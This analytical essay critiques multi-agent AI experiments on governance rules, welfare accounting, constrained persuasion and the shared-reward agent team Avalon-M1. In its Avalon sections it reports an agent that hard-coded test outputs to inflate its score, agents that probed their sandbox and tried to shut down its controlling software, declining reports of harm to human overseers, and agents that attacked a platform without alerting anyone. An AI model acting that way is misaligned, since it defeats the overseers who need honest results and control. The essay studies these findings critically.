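Total welfare was 181.38 in the baseline scenario, which had no governance, and 108.50 under strict governance, a drop of 40.2%. Toxicity was 0.300 in both scenarios. The strict rules were a 10% tax, a 25% chance of an audit, suspension above a toxicity of 0.35, and a loss of 15% of reputation per round. The developers call the difference in welfare the "cost of governance" and conclude that the rules removed value from the system without materially improving safety.

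But the rules were not the only difference between the two scenarios:

| | Baseline | Strict governance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunistic agents | 1 | 2 |
| Deceptive agents | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial agents | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from a good outcome, s⁺ | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Loss from a bad outcome, s⁻ | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Harm, h | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight of reputation, w | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Welfare per agent fell by 57%, from 36.3 to 15.5, a larger drop than in the total because the strict scenario has seven agents instead of five. At a toxicity of 0.3, an average interaction also yields a larger surplus in the strict scenario, 1.3 against 1.1. But one of the two extra agents is trying to do harm. These differences push the total in opposite directions, so the 40.2% drop in total welfare could overstate or understate how much the rules reduce welfare.

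The equal toxicity is misleading for the same reason. The seven agents include an extra opportunist and an adversary, so we would expect them to be more toxic than the five without governance. If the rules reduced their toxicity to the level of the five, the rules did improve safety.

To find out, the developers would have to run the same seven agents with no rules at all, which they do not report. They did vary the rules one at a time in the strict scenario. These are the results, averaged over five runs, when one rule is removed or relaxed and the rest stay in place:

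| Change to the strict rules | Welfare | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108.50 | 0.2996 |
| No tax | 136.15 | 0.2936 |
| No audits | 111.89 | 0.2985 |
| No reputation decay | 117.72 | 0.2922 |
| Suspension above 0.65 instead of 0.35 | 146.99 | 0.3265 |

The tax, the audits and the reputation decay lowered welfare without reducing toxicity, while suspension lowered both welfare and toxicity. The developers' conclusion therefore fits the first three rules, but the comparison with the baseline hid the effect of suspension.

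If the four welfare gains simply added up, the seven agents' total welfare would be about 187 with the rules removed or relaxed, and the strict rules would reduce it by 42%. This reduction is close to the headline figure, but it's a rough estimate because the rules can interact. For example, a tax takes less from agents that are already suspended.

Part of the effect of reputation decay also comes from how payoff is defined. Each agent's payoff includes a reputation term, so a rule that shrinks reputations lowers the total even if the agents trade exactly as before.

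### Charging agents for harm

The developers also raised the harm charge in steps from 0 to 1. Welfare fell from 262.14 to −67.51, while toxicity stayed at 0.3150 throughout. They concluded that charging agents for all the harm they cause makes the system unsustainable.

The charge seems to have changed only the payoffs. Welfare fell by almost exactly 33 for each increase of 0.1 in the charge. The payoff equations predict a straight line if the agents keep doing the same things, because ρ then multiplies a fixed amount of harm. Toxicity's average and its spread between runs were also identical, to four decimal places, at every level of the charge.

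If both parties pay, the total fall of 329.65 is twice the harm, so the harm itself comes to about 164.8. The reported welfare can then be corrected by adding back the charges and subtracting the harm once. Only the first two columns in this table are the developers' figures, and the rest is arithmetic:

| Charge ρ | Reported welfare | Charges paid | Harm | Welfare + charges − harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
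| 0 | 262.1 | 0 | 164.8 | 97.3 |
| 0.1 | 229.2 | 33.0 | 164.8 | 97.3 |
| 0.3 | 163.2 | 98.9 | 164.8 | 97.3 |
| 0.5 | 97.3 | 164.8 | 164.8 | 97.3 |
| 0.7 | 31.4 | 230.8 | 164.8 | 97.3 |
| 1 | −67.5 | 329.7 | 164.8 | 97.3 |

On this reading, the agents create about 97 more than they destroy, whatever the charge is. Reported welfare overstates this by 165 when the charge is 0, because it leaves the harm out, and understates it by the same amount when the charge is 1, because it counts the harm twice. Raising the charge changes how welfare is calculated without making the system less sustainable.

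The reading depends on both parties paying the full charge, which we can test against the other published numbers.

1. The harm in this experiment is h = 2 and toxicity is 0.315, so an average interaction does 0.63 of harm. A total of 164.8 therefore implies about 262 accepted interactions.
2. In every scenario with h = 2, a good outcome is worth 2 and a bad one costs 1. The average surplus is then 0.685 × 2 − 0.315 = 1.055.
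3. So 262 interactions should create a surplus of about 276. Reported welfare with no charge is 262, about 5% less, and a 5% tax, which is the rate in the governed scenarios with h = 2, could account for the difference.
4. If only one party paid, the harm would be 329.65. The same steps would give 523 interactions and a surplus of 552, which is more than twice the reported welfare.

The project page also fits this reading. SWARM reports that populations with only 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than entirely honest ones, but calls this an artifact of how the simulation prices harm. The result disappears once the charge reaches 0.5, and SWARM describes a charge of 0.5 or more as full pricing of harm. A lower charge leaves some of the harm that dishonest agents do out of the welfare total.

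### Where the tax goes

A tax raises the same question, because somebody normally receives the money. In an economy, the revenue can pay for roads or go back to the taxpayers in equal shares. In the simulation it disappears, which lowers the total. SWARM says that the tax reduces exploitation and lowers welfare, and the developers call the fall in welfare a pure deadweight loss. Economists use that term for value that nobody gets, so it doesn't include tax revenue.

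In a companion experiment, a 15% tax reduced welfare by 25.1, from 165.1 to 140.0. The developers attribute this to fewer interactions, but 15% of 165.1 is 24.8, so if the tax took 15% of payoffs, almost the entire loss was tax revenue. Counting that revenue as welfare would bring the total back to 164.7.

In the strict scenario, the tax also seems to have caused some real loss beyond the revenue it collected. A 10% tax lowered welfare by 20%, and a 30% tax lowered it by 47%, from 136.15 to 72.40. Revenue of 10% or 30% would account for only part of these drops. Toxicity also rose, from 0.294 without the tax to 0.313 at 30%, so the mix of interactions must have changed. The size of the real loss is hard to determine without knowing exactly how the code calculates the tax. For example, if each party paid 10% of the whole surplus instead of 10% of its own payoff, revenue alone would come to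 20%.

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues use a definition that handles such transfers better in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*. They study institutions that pay or punish agents to promote cooperation, and define social welfare as the population's total payoff minus the institution's spending. If an institution pays a cooperative agent 2, the population's payoff and the institution's spending both rise by 2, so the payment cancels out and only its effect on behaviour counts. By the same logic, a tax that takes 2 from an agent should count as a gain of 2 for the institution.

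Leaving out harm and revenue also distorts comparisons between scenarios. The highest welfare of all, 354.80, came from a scenario with three threshold dancers among eight agents, although every run failed the developers' safety criteria. Toxicity there was 0.353. If we estimate the number of interactions as before, subtract the harm and add back the 5% tax, the total is about 93, compared with about 82 for the five agents of the baseline. The lead shrinks from 173 to 11, and per agent the threshold dancers' scenario is now behind. (This ignores reputation, and assumes that neither scenario had a harm charge.)

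### Suspending harmful agents

Suspension is different from a tax or a charge because it directly changes who can interact. These are the results in the strict scenario at different thresholds:

| Suspend above a toxicity of | Welfare | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 38.21 | 0.3347 |
| 0.35 | 108.50 | 0.2996 |
| 0.50 | 143.88 | 0.3327 |
| 0.65 | 146.99 | 0.3265 |
| 0.80 | 146.99 | 0.3265 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.65 to 0.35 reduced toxicity by 8% but also reduced welfare by 26%. Lowering it further, to 0.20, made both worse.

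The likely reason is that a threshold of 0.20 suspends the wrong agents. In a check of how the score works, the developers found that honest agents have an average p of 0.742, which is a toxicity of 0.258. With a threshold of 0.35 they usually stay in, but with a threshold of 0.20 they are over the limit most of the time. Removing honest agents lowers the surplus and leaves the others a larger share of the remaining interactions. (The same check gives adversarial agents an average p of 0.098. This is below the minimum of 0.119 that the formula allows, so these averages may not come from quite the same settings.)

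An 8% reduction in toxicity for 26% of welfare looks like a bad bargain. But toxicity is an average per interaction, so it misses the harm that a rule prevents by stopping interactions altogether. We can estimate this from the payoffs in the strict scenario, where a good outcome is worth 2.5 and a bad one costs 1.5:

1. At a threshold of 0.35, an average interaction has a surplus of 0.7004 × 2.5 − 0.2996 × 1.5 = 1.30. At 0.65 it is 1.19.
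2. Dividing welfare by these numbers suggests that the stricter threshold reduced the number of interactions by about a third.
3. Multiplying by toxicity, the total expected harm fell by about 38%.
4. With h = 3, and with the 10% tax added back, the surplus minus the harm is about 37 at the stricter threshold and 29 at the looser one.

Including the harm in the total removes the trade-off, just as including the outsider meant that the ban on P no longer lowered the total. The estimate is rough because it leaves out reputation and audit penalties. The result also depends on the size of the harm, and if h were below about 2.5, the looser threshold would have the higher total.

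A low rate of harm can also mean that agents are hardly interacting. In a scenario where four of the eight agents were adversarial, the agents stopped interacting after an early phase of exploitation, and welfare then stayed at 110.12. Toxicity was 0.308, close to the baseline, but that score covers only the interactions that took place before they stopped.

### Agents that respond to the charge

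The harm charge had no effect on behaviour because scripted agents do not react to it. The developers acknowledge that the agents treat the rules as accounting penalties, and they attribute the fall in welfare to this lack of adaptation rather than to the pricing of harm as such.

The purpose of such a charge is to change which interactions agents accept. Economists call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed making people pay for the harm they do to others. Take the payoffs from the charging experiment again (2 for a good outcome, −1 for a bad one, and a harm of 2), with the surplus divided equally. The surplus is 3p − 1 and the harm is 2(1 − p). An agent that looks only at its own payoff accepts if

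½(3p − 1) ≥ 2ρ(1 − p)

With no charge, an agent accepts any interaction with p above 0.33. A charge of 0.5 raises this threshold to 0.6, and a charge of 1 raises it to 0.71. An interaction does more good than harm if 3p − 1 exceeds 2(1 − p), which happens when p is above 0.6. So a charge of 0.5 on each party gives exactly the right incentive. A charge of 1 would make agents refuse some interactions that do more good than harm, and with no charge they accept many that do more harm than good.

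In another companion experiment, the developers let the threshold for accepting an interaction adapt. At a charge of 1, toxicity fell by 34% and welfare rose by 137%. They also report that welfare recovered when learning agents could improve their work after a rejection. Both results support the idea that the charge can reduce harm when agents respond to it. The 137% is hard to interpret, though, because the developers don't give the starting total. In the main experiment, welfare at this charge was negative, and a percentage increase from a negative number has no clear meaning.

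The developers also acknowledge that they have not calibrated the formula that turns scores into probabilities against human judgements, that the rules for accepting an interaction are simpler than in real systems, and that every agent belongs to one of a few known types. They ran some tests with language models in place of scripts, but on a small budget. In one of these, GPT-4o mini refused about 73 out of 80 trades in a market with deceptive partners. When agents refuse nine trades out of ten, a tax or a suspension rule has much less activity to reduce, so the welfare losses seen with scripted agents may not apply to language models.

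### Rules for an agent that persuades others

Rules can also lower cooperation, which this kind of research often uses as its measure of success. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulate a population in which a language model tries to persuade agents to cooperate. They ask whether limiting how the model may persuade the agents is worth the resulting loss of cooperation.

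The population has 80 agents on a scale-free network, in which a few agents, the hubs, have far more connections than the rest. Every 10 steps, for 100 steps, Llama 3.3 70B sees a summary of the population and proposes a campaign of messages. The researchers add variants of its proposal, including some that deliberately break the rules, to make six candidates. One of three procedures then selects a campaign:

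- With no constraints, the system picks the candidate with the largest expected boost to cooperation.
- With hard rules only, it rejects campaigns that use fear, make exaggerated or misleading claims, or exceed a maximum intensity of 0.8. It picks the most intense of those left.
- With full constraints, it applies the same rules and then scores the remaining candidates, with penalties for intensity, pressure and the risk of manipulation. It also reduces each dose of messages by 30% and makes its effect fade faster.

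The unconstrained system chose a fear campaign all ten times, and the other two always chose a moral appeal. But the language model itself proposed only moral appeals with factual claims. The fear campaigns were among the candidates the researchers had added. The experiment therefore tests how to choose between campaigns, not whether a language model would propose manipulative ones on its own.

It also provides little evidence about the separate rules against fear and misleading claims. Over the whole run, the fully constrained system rejected 23 of 60 candidates, and all 23 exceeded the maximum intensity, so a limit on intensity alone would have rejected the same ones.

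Here are the averages over five runs of each procedure:

| | Full constraints | Hard rules only | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.860 |
| Autonomy | 0.989 | 0.965 | 0.892 |
| Integrity | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.965 |
| Fairness | 0.983 | 0.958 | 0.879 |
| Composite score | 0.737 | 0.726 | 0.650 |

Cooperation is the share of agents that cooperate, integrity concerns the honesty of what agents hear, and fairness concerns how evenly the campaigns affect hubs and other agents. The paper's headline figures come from a single run, in which full constraints lowered cooperation from 0.873 to 0.770, raised autonomy from 0.867 to 0.985 and integrity from 0.959 to 0.995, and raised the composite score by 14.9%, from 0.645 to 0.741. Eight of the 15 single-run values lie slightly outside the confidence intervals from the five runs, although De Curtò and de Zarzà say that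 all of them lie within.

The autonomy score doesn't come from observing how freely the agents decide. It is calculated from the same quantity that makes them cooperate. If d is an agent's disposition to cooperate, e its accumulated exposure to messages and s its susceptibility, then

- probability of cooperating = σ(−0.25 + 2.1d + 0.85es)
- autonomy = 1 − 0.18 × (average of es)

The function σ turns any number into a probability that rises with the number, so more exposure raises cooperation and lowers autonomy by definition. With the average es inferred from the autonomy scores, the first equation predicts a cooperation gap of about 9 points for an agent with the average starting disposition. The measured gap was 10 points. The model assumes the conflict between cooperation and autonomy, so the experiment can't be evidence for it. In the model, a truthful message also lowers autonomy exactly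 as much as a frightening one with the same exposure.

### How the composite score decides

The composite, which de Curtò and de Zarzà call the Ethical Cooperation Score, multiplies the four measures:

composite = cooperation × autonomy × integrity × fairness

They multiplied the measures so that a high value on one could not make up for a collapse in another. Like Nash welfare, the composite has this property when a score is near zero. But none of the scores here is near zero, and in this range a gain on one measure can readily offset a loss on another. For example, a 10% rise in cooperation offsets a fall of about 9% in autonomy.

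The verdict depends on what goes into the score and how much each part counts. These are five ways of scoring the same results, calculated from the averages above:

| Score | Full constraints | Hard rules only | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation alone | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.860 |
| Cooperation × autonomy | 0.753 | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| Average of all four | 0.933 | 0.927 | 0.899 |
| Product of all four | 0.737 | 0.726 | 0.650 |
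| Product of all four, with cooperation squared | 0.561 | 0.577 | 0.560 |

Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them does not change the ranking, although de Curtò and de Zarzà argue that an average could not replace the product. Including fairness and integrity affects the ranking much more. When only cooperation and autonomy count, full constraints rank last. If cooperation counts twice, the hard rules alone rank first and the other two conditions are nearly tied.

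The fairness score contributes most to the unconstrained system's last place, and fairness could also reasonably be measured differently. Under full constraints, the difference in exposure between hubs and other agents was much smaller because all agents received far fewer messages. Relative to that lower average, however, exposure was less evenly spread. In the single run, its Gini coefficient was 0.254 under full constraints and 0.198 without constraints, so a fairness measure based on the Gini coefficient would have favoured the unconstrained system.

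The advantage of full constraints over hard rules alone is small, and the confidence intervals for their composite scores overlap. De Curtò and de Zarzà attribute the advantage to the more careful choice of campaigns. In the single run, that choice made the campaigns only 11% less intense, while average exposure was 63% lower. Most of the reduction in exposure probably came from the smaller doses and faster fading, which don't depend on which campaign the system chooses. When de Curtò and de Zarzà varied four features of the population, such as how susceptible agents are, the order of the three procedures never changed. They did not vary the weights in the composite.

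None of these scores measures total welfare, because agents in this model receive no payoffs. How a fall in cooperation affects welfare depends on the game. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues likewise treat the frequency of cooperation and social welfare as separate goals in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*. Suppose that agents cooperate independently at the rates in the table. In the first prisoner's dilemma above, where mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, lowering the rate from 0.860 to 0.761 reduces a pair's average total from 5.68 to 5.41, or about 5%. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 0.5, where each contributed coin loses half its value, the same change raises the average total for five players from 2.85 to 3.10.

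The experiment also lacks a control group that received no messages. About 65% of the agents cooperated at the start. If they had continued at that rate without receiving messages, their autonomy would have been 1 by the formula, and their integrity and fairness presumably 1 as well. Their composite score would then have been about 0.65, the same as the score for the unconstrained campaign, which raised cooperation to 86%.

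## An organisation of language-model agents trained on one shared reward

When agents have separate rewards, one agent's gain can reduce another's reward, as in the commons games. A designer can remove this conflict by training every agent on the group's total reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) at the company General Reasoning trained a language model this way.

Avalon-M1-Mini works as an organisation of agents. A chief agent, the CEO, reads the task and can hire up to eight specialists, such as a data engineer or a tester. All the agents share the same model weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. They differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and written so far. They share files and a message board, and each can read its teammates' full records.

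In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) posed the general problem behind this design: what reward should each learning agent get so that the agents together achieve a high score for the whole system, which they call the world utility? With badly chosen rewards, the agents work against each other. The simplest choice is to give each agent the world utility itself.

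### How the shared reward trains the team

Each training update works roughly as follows:

1. The team works on a task until the CEO finishes, the task ends or time runs out. The time limit rose from two hours to just over five during training.
2. The trainer adds up all the rewards that any agent received. This is the familiar sum of returns, without discounting, for a single episode.
3. The model attempts the same task 16 times. The trainer compares each attempt's total with the average of the 16, and the scaled difference is that attempt's advantage.
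4. Every token (a word or part of a word) that any agent wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the average total reward is 6 and one attempt earns 8, with 7 coming from agent A's actions and 1 from agent B's. The attempt is 2 above average, so training reinforces both agents' tokens equally, as it would if B had earned the 7 and A the 1. An agent therefore can't improve its training signal by taking reward from a teammate. Shared weights alone would not have this effect, because copies that each learned from their own reward could still learn to compete.

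The total also includes penalties that are not part of the task, such as those for faulty tool calls and for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allows. A team that does equally well with fewer hires therefore gets a lower score.

### Who earned the reward

Because training treats A and B equally, it reinforces what B did even if B wasted its time or got in A's way. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes this problem for pairs of language models in which one proposes the reasoning and the other writes the answer.

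*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal, 2026) proves that a shared reward pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but noisily, because each agent's signal also depends on how well all the others happened to do. Suppose agent B has a useful action that adds 1 to the total, while the rest of the total varies by about 10 from one attempt to the next. For B's effect to be twice the random error in the estimate, the trainer would need about 800 attempts with the action and 800 without it.

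To reduce this noise, several methods estimate each agent's contribution. The counterfactual method estimates how the result would change without one agent's contribution, with the others held fixed. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) replaces one message with an alternative, lets the rest of the team run to the end and observes the reward.

Rewarding agents only for their own successes can bring back the conflict. Ben-Gal studies systems where several agents produce answers and a router uses only one. If only the chosen agent gets the reward, each agent learns to get itself chosen, even when a competitor's answer would have earned a higher reward. A suitable signal of each agent's contribution avoids this bias and, in a test with nine agents, led to faster learning than the shared reward.

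Zarov and colleagues rely on large batches instead of such an estimate, starting with 200 groups of attempts per update and later using up to 900. They are unsure whether batches of this size would be enough for teams of hundreds of agents.

### What the extra agents add

Over 200 updates, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, so the shared reward was good enough for the model to learn from despite the noise.

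On the same benchmarks, the trained model scored 3.6 points higher on average as a team with up to eight specialists than it did alone. The gap was much wider on IMO-ProofBench-Advanced, a test of difficult mathematical proofs, where it scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% as a team. But a team also writes far more text than a single agent, usually four to eight times as much, and a model often does better when it can write more. Zarov and colleagues therefore tested two other ways of using the extra computation. The last column averages the 14 benchmarks on which they tried all four:

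| Way of working | Proofs | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.8% | 52.2% |
| One agent that must write as many tokens as the team | 38.8% | 55.9% |
| Eight separate agents, with a selector that picks one answer | 34.8% | 55.5% |
| CEO and up to eight specialists | 39.0% | 56.3% |

When the single agent wrote as many tokens as the team, the team's lead on the proofs shrank from 15.2 points to 0.2, and its average lead was 0.4. The team's main advantage was speed. By an estimate that leaves out queueing, it needed 48 minutes per proof problem, compared with 132 for that single agent. On some tasks, extra agents lowered performance. The score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, fell from 48.3% to 41.6%, and in a betting simulation the team lost 23% of its money while the single agent lost 4%.

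A high training reward did not always mean useful work either. In one task, the agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One agent instead stored the expected outputs of the test programs in a table and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt had scored 289. Because the whole team shares the reward, a trick like this reinforces everything every teammate wrote during the attempt. Zarov and colleagues fixed problems of various kinds in 114 training environments.

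### Helping teammates and cooperating elsewhere

The agents helped one another more during training, as the share of team attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% towards 60%. To see whether this carried over to situations outside training, Zarov and colleagues tested ten versions of the model, from update 50 to update 200, in several games and scenarios.

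The clearest change was in a stag hunt with eight agents and three rounds. A round succeeds if at least six agents choose the stag, and an agent that chooses the hare gets 4 tokens either way. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

The agents talked more about the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but not more about self-interest. Safety can be a good reason to choose the hare even for an agent that wants the highest total for the group. If only four others hunt the stag, an agent that joins them can't make the hunt succeed, but one that chooses the hare adds 4 tokens to the total. Training on a shared reward removes the conflict between teammates, but each agent still has to predict what the others will do.

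The agents also seem to have influenced one another. If eight agents each chose the stag independently with probability 0.56, at least six would do so in about 24% of rounds. The actual success rate was 49%, so some groups probably kept hunting together while others gave up.

In a public goods game, agents gave 49% of their tokens at update 50, 81% at update 100, 31% at update 150 and 51% at update 200. When they could punish one another, they gave 94–97% throughout. Zarov and colleagues report contributions but not payoffs, so we don't know whether the higher contributions were worth the cost of the punishments.

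Another test split eight agents into two teams. Each agent could keep its tokens, spend them on its own team, spend them against the other team or put them in a pool that benefited all eight. Spending against the other team fell from 56% at update 50 to about 2%, then rose to 10–12%. The agents mostly kept the tokens they no longer spent on attacks, or gave them to their own team. The pool for all eight never received more than 1%.

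Cooperation held up better in a fishing game, where the agents asked for close to the sustainable quota and the stock never collapsed. It also held up for most of training in a scenario where eight crew members had too little air and two had to leave and die for the other six to survive. Enough of them left in time in all 270 runs up to update 190, but two of the 30 runs at update 200 failed. The crew drew lots, most of those drawn refused to leave, and the air ran out. A rule that made the lottery binding could have saved most of the crew.

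So shared reward in training did not produce general cooperation. It is unclear whether it made cooperation worse, because Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model on single-agent tasks alone. Reinforcement learning of any kind might have made the agents more cautious in the stag hunt. Zarov and colleagues also report no results from before update 50, so the effect of the first quarter of training is unknown.

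### Refusing harm and reporting it

Zarov and colleagues also tested what the agents did when someone might come to harm. They designed these tests after a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and none of them alerted a human.

In one scenario, the agents could take control away from a human committee and could also report concerns to an inspector. In a second, they played engineers whose company wanted them to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack that would get them credit for an unsolvable task.

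| Scenario | Harmful act | Reported at update 50 | Reported at update 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | no agent did it | 100% of runs | at most 7% of runs |
| Doctored report | at least 99% refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Cyberattack | no agent joined | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |

Refusal hardly changed. Reporting fell early in the control and cyberattack scenarios and did not recover. In the doctored-report scenario, it fell to 36–38%, returned to 68% at update 190 and ended at 53%, not significantly different from its starting level.

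In most cases the agents still recognised the problem. For example, up to update 180, some agent considered alerting the human evaluators in almost every cyberattack run. The share of runs where this happened fell to 70% at update 200, but from update 186 onwards the agents pressing for the attack ran on a different version of the model, so the later figures are not fully comparable with the earlier ones. Reporting had already almost stopped by update 150, before that change.

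Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity. They hypothesise that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team, but say their experiments do not isolate the cause. The hypothesis is plausible but incomplete, because the rewards they list include none for refusing harmful acts either, yet refusal stayed high. One possible explanation is that reporting takes time, while refusing can take almost none. Time was scarce in training, where 35–50% of attempts typically ran until the limit.

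The refusals also come from a few test scenarios. During training, agents in 25 of the environments probed the system they were running on, and some tried to shut down the software that controlled their sandbox, the isolated space they worked in.

### What a rule about reporting would cost

A report mainly benefits people outside the team. Suppose writing one takes time that would have earned the team a reward of 0.1, and the report has a 1% chance of preventing harm worth 50 to others. The team loses 0.1, while outsiders gain 0.5 in expectation. The report therefore raises the expected total for everyone by 0.4, but training on the team's reward alone discourages it.

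Wolpert and Tumer point out that we define a world utility from outside a system, and that a change that raises one world utility can lower another. The task reward in Avalon measures what the environments' designers chose to count. Training on that reward doesn't account for human oversight unless somebody adds it to the reward or protects it with a constraint.

Zarov and colleagues imposed no such constraint, so their results do not show how much a reporting rule would reduce task reward. They plan to try rewarding reports. If a bonus for reporting counts towards the total, the total will understate any loss of task reward. For example, if each report earns a bonus of 1 and a team makes five reports but loses 3 points of task reward, its training total rises by 2.

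A better experiment would train several teams from the same starting model, on the same tasks and with the same amount of compute. Every task would include a way to report problems, but only some would contain a planted problem. One set of teams would learn from task reward alone. The others would also have limits, some stricter than others, on how often they could miss a problem or raise a false alarm. The researchers would then compare the teams' task reward, excluding all bonuses and penalties, and check whether the teams also report kinds of problems they had not seen in training.

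This would measure the change in the learned outcome. Measuring the loss at the optimum would again require tasks small enough to solve exactly. The researchers would also need to train single agents under the same limits to tell whether working in a team affects the loss.

### When the number of copies can change

If the number of agents is fixed, counting a shared reward once gives the same ranking as counting it once for each agent. The rankings can differ when the CEO can hire more copies. On Terminal-Bench, one agent scored 48.3% and the team scored 41.6%. If the team had nine members and we credited each of them with the shared result, their scores would add up to 374%, and the team would rank above the single agent despite performing worse.

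Zarov and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting each reward only once, but their total leaves out the computation needed to run the copies. The time limit discourages slow work but not the use of many agents in parallel, and the penalty for unused places encourages the CEO to hire.

Their benchmark results also show what happens when the number of copies has a limit. These are the averages over the 16 benchmarks:

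| Most specialists the CEO could hire | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48.7% |
| 2 | 52.8% |
| 4 | 53.2% |
| 8 | 52.3% |

A CEO that may hire eight specialists can still hire only four, so raising the limit cannot lower the best possible score. The trained teams did slightly worse with the higher limit, perhaps because the penalty had taught the CEO to hire more specialists than it needed, but the differences are small enough that they may be due to chance. Zarov and colleagues worry that more capable collectives could have a reason to seize resources if their performance grows with their size. A designer who shares that worry might limit teams to two specialists, which would not have lowered the average score on these benchmarks.

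The number of copies raises a different problem if the copies themselves have welfare and their rewards measure it, both of which are doubtful. Harsanyi could treat the total and the average as equivalent because he held the number of people fixed. They can disagree when the number changes:

| | One copy at 10 | Nine copies at 2 each |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 18 |
| Average | 10 | 2 |
| Total after subtracting 3 from each return | 7 | −9 |
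| Average after subtracting 3 from each return | 7 | −1 |

A safety rule that allows only one copy lowers the total by 8 but raises the average by 8.

The last two rows show that the zero point affects the ranking, unlike when the number of agents was fixed. Subtracting 3 from every return lowers one total by 3 and the other by 27, which reverses their order. Anyone who uses the total to decide how many copies to run must therefore know what level of reward makes a copy's existence neither good nor bad for it. The design of a training reward doesn't provide that level. The average ranks the two groups the same way wherever the zero is.

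The average can rise without anyone being better off. If three copies have welfare of 10, 10 and 4, the average is 8. Removing the third copy raises it to 10, even though that copy may have had an existence worth having. The total avoids this problem, but it ranks 1,000 copies at 0.1 each (100 in all) above nine copies at 10 each (90 in all). The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the human version of this result, in which a huge population with lives barely worth living counts as better than a smaller, happier one.

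Both measures also require counting individuals, which is hard for copies with the same weights. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques that would benefit the others. Cassel and colleagues suggest that these agents may have treated the whole swarm as their identity, but say it is unclear why they cooperated. How agents see themselves would not settle how many subjects there are. But if the swarm were a single subject, hiring another specialist would not add anyone to the sum, and the total and the average would be the same.
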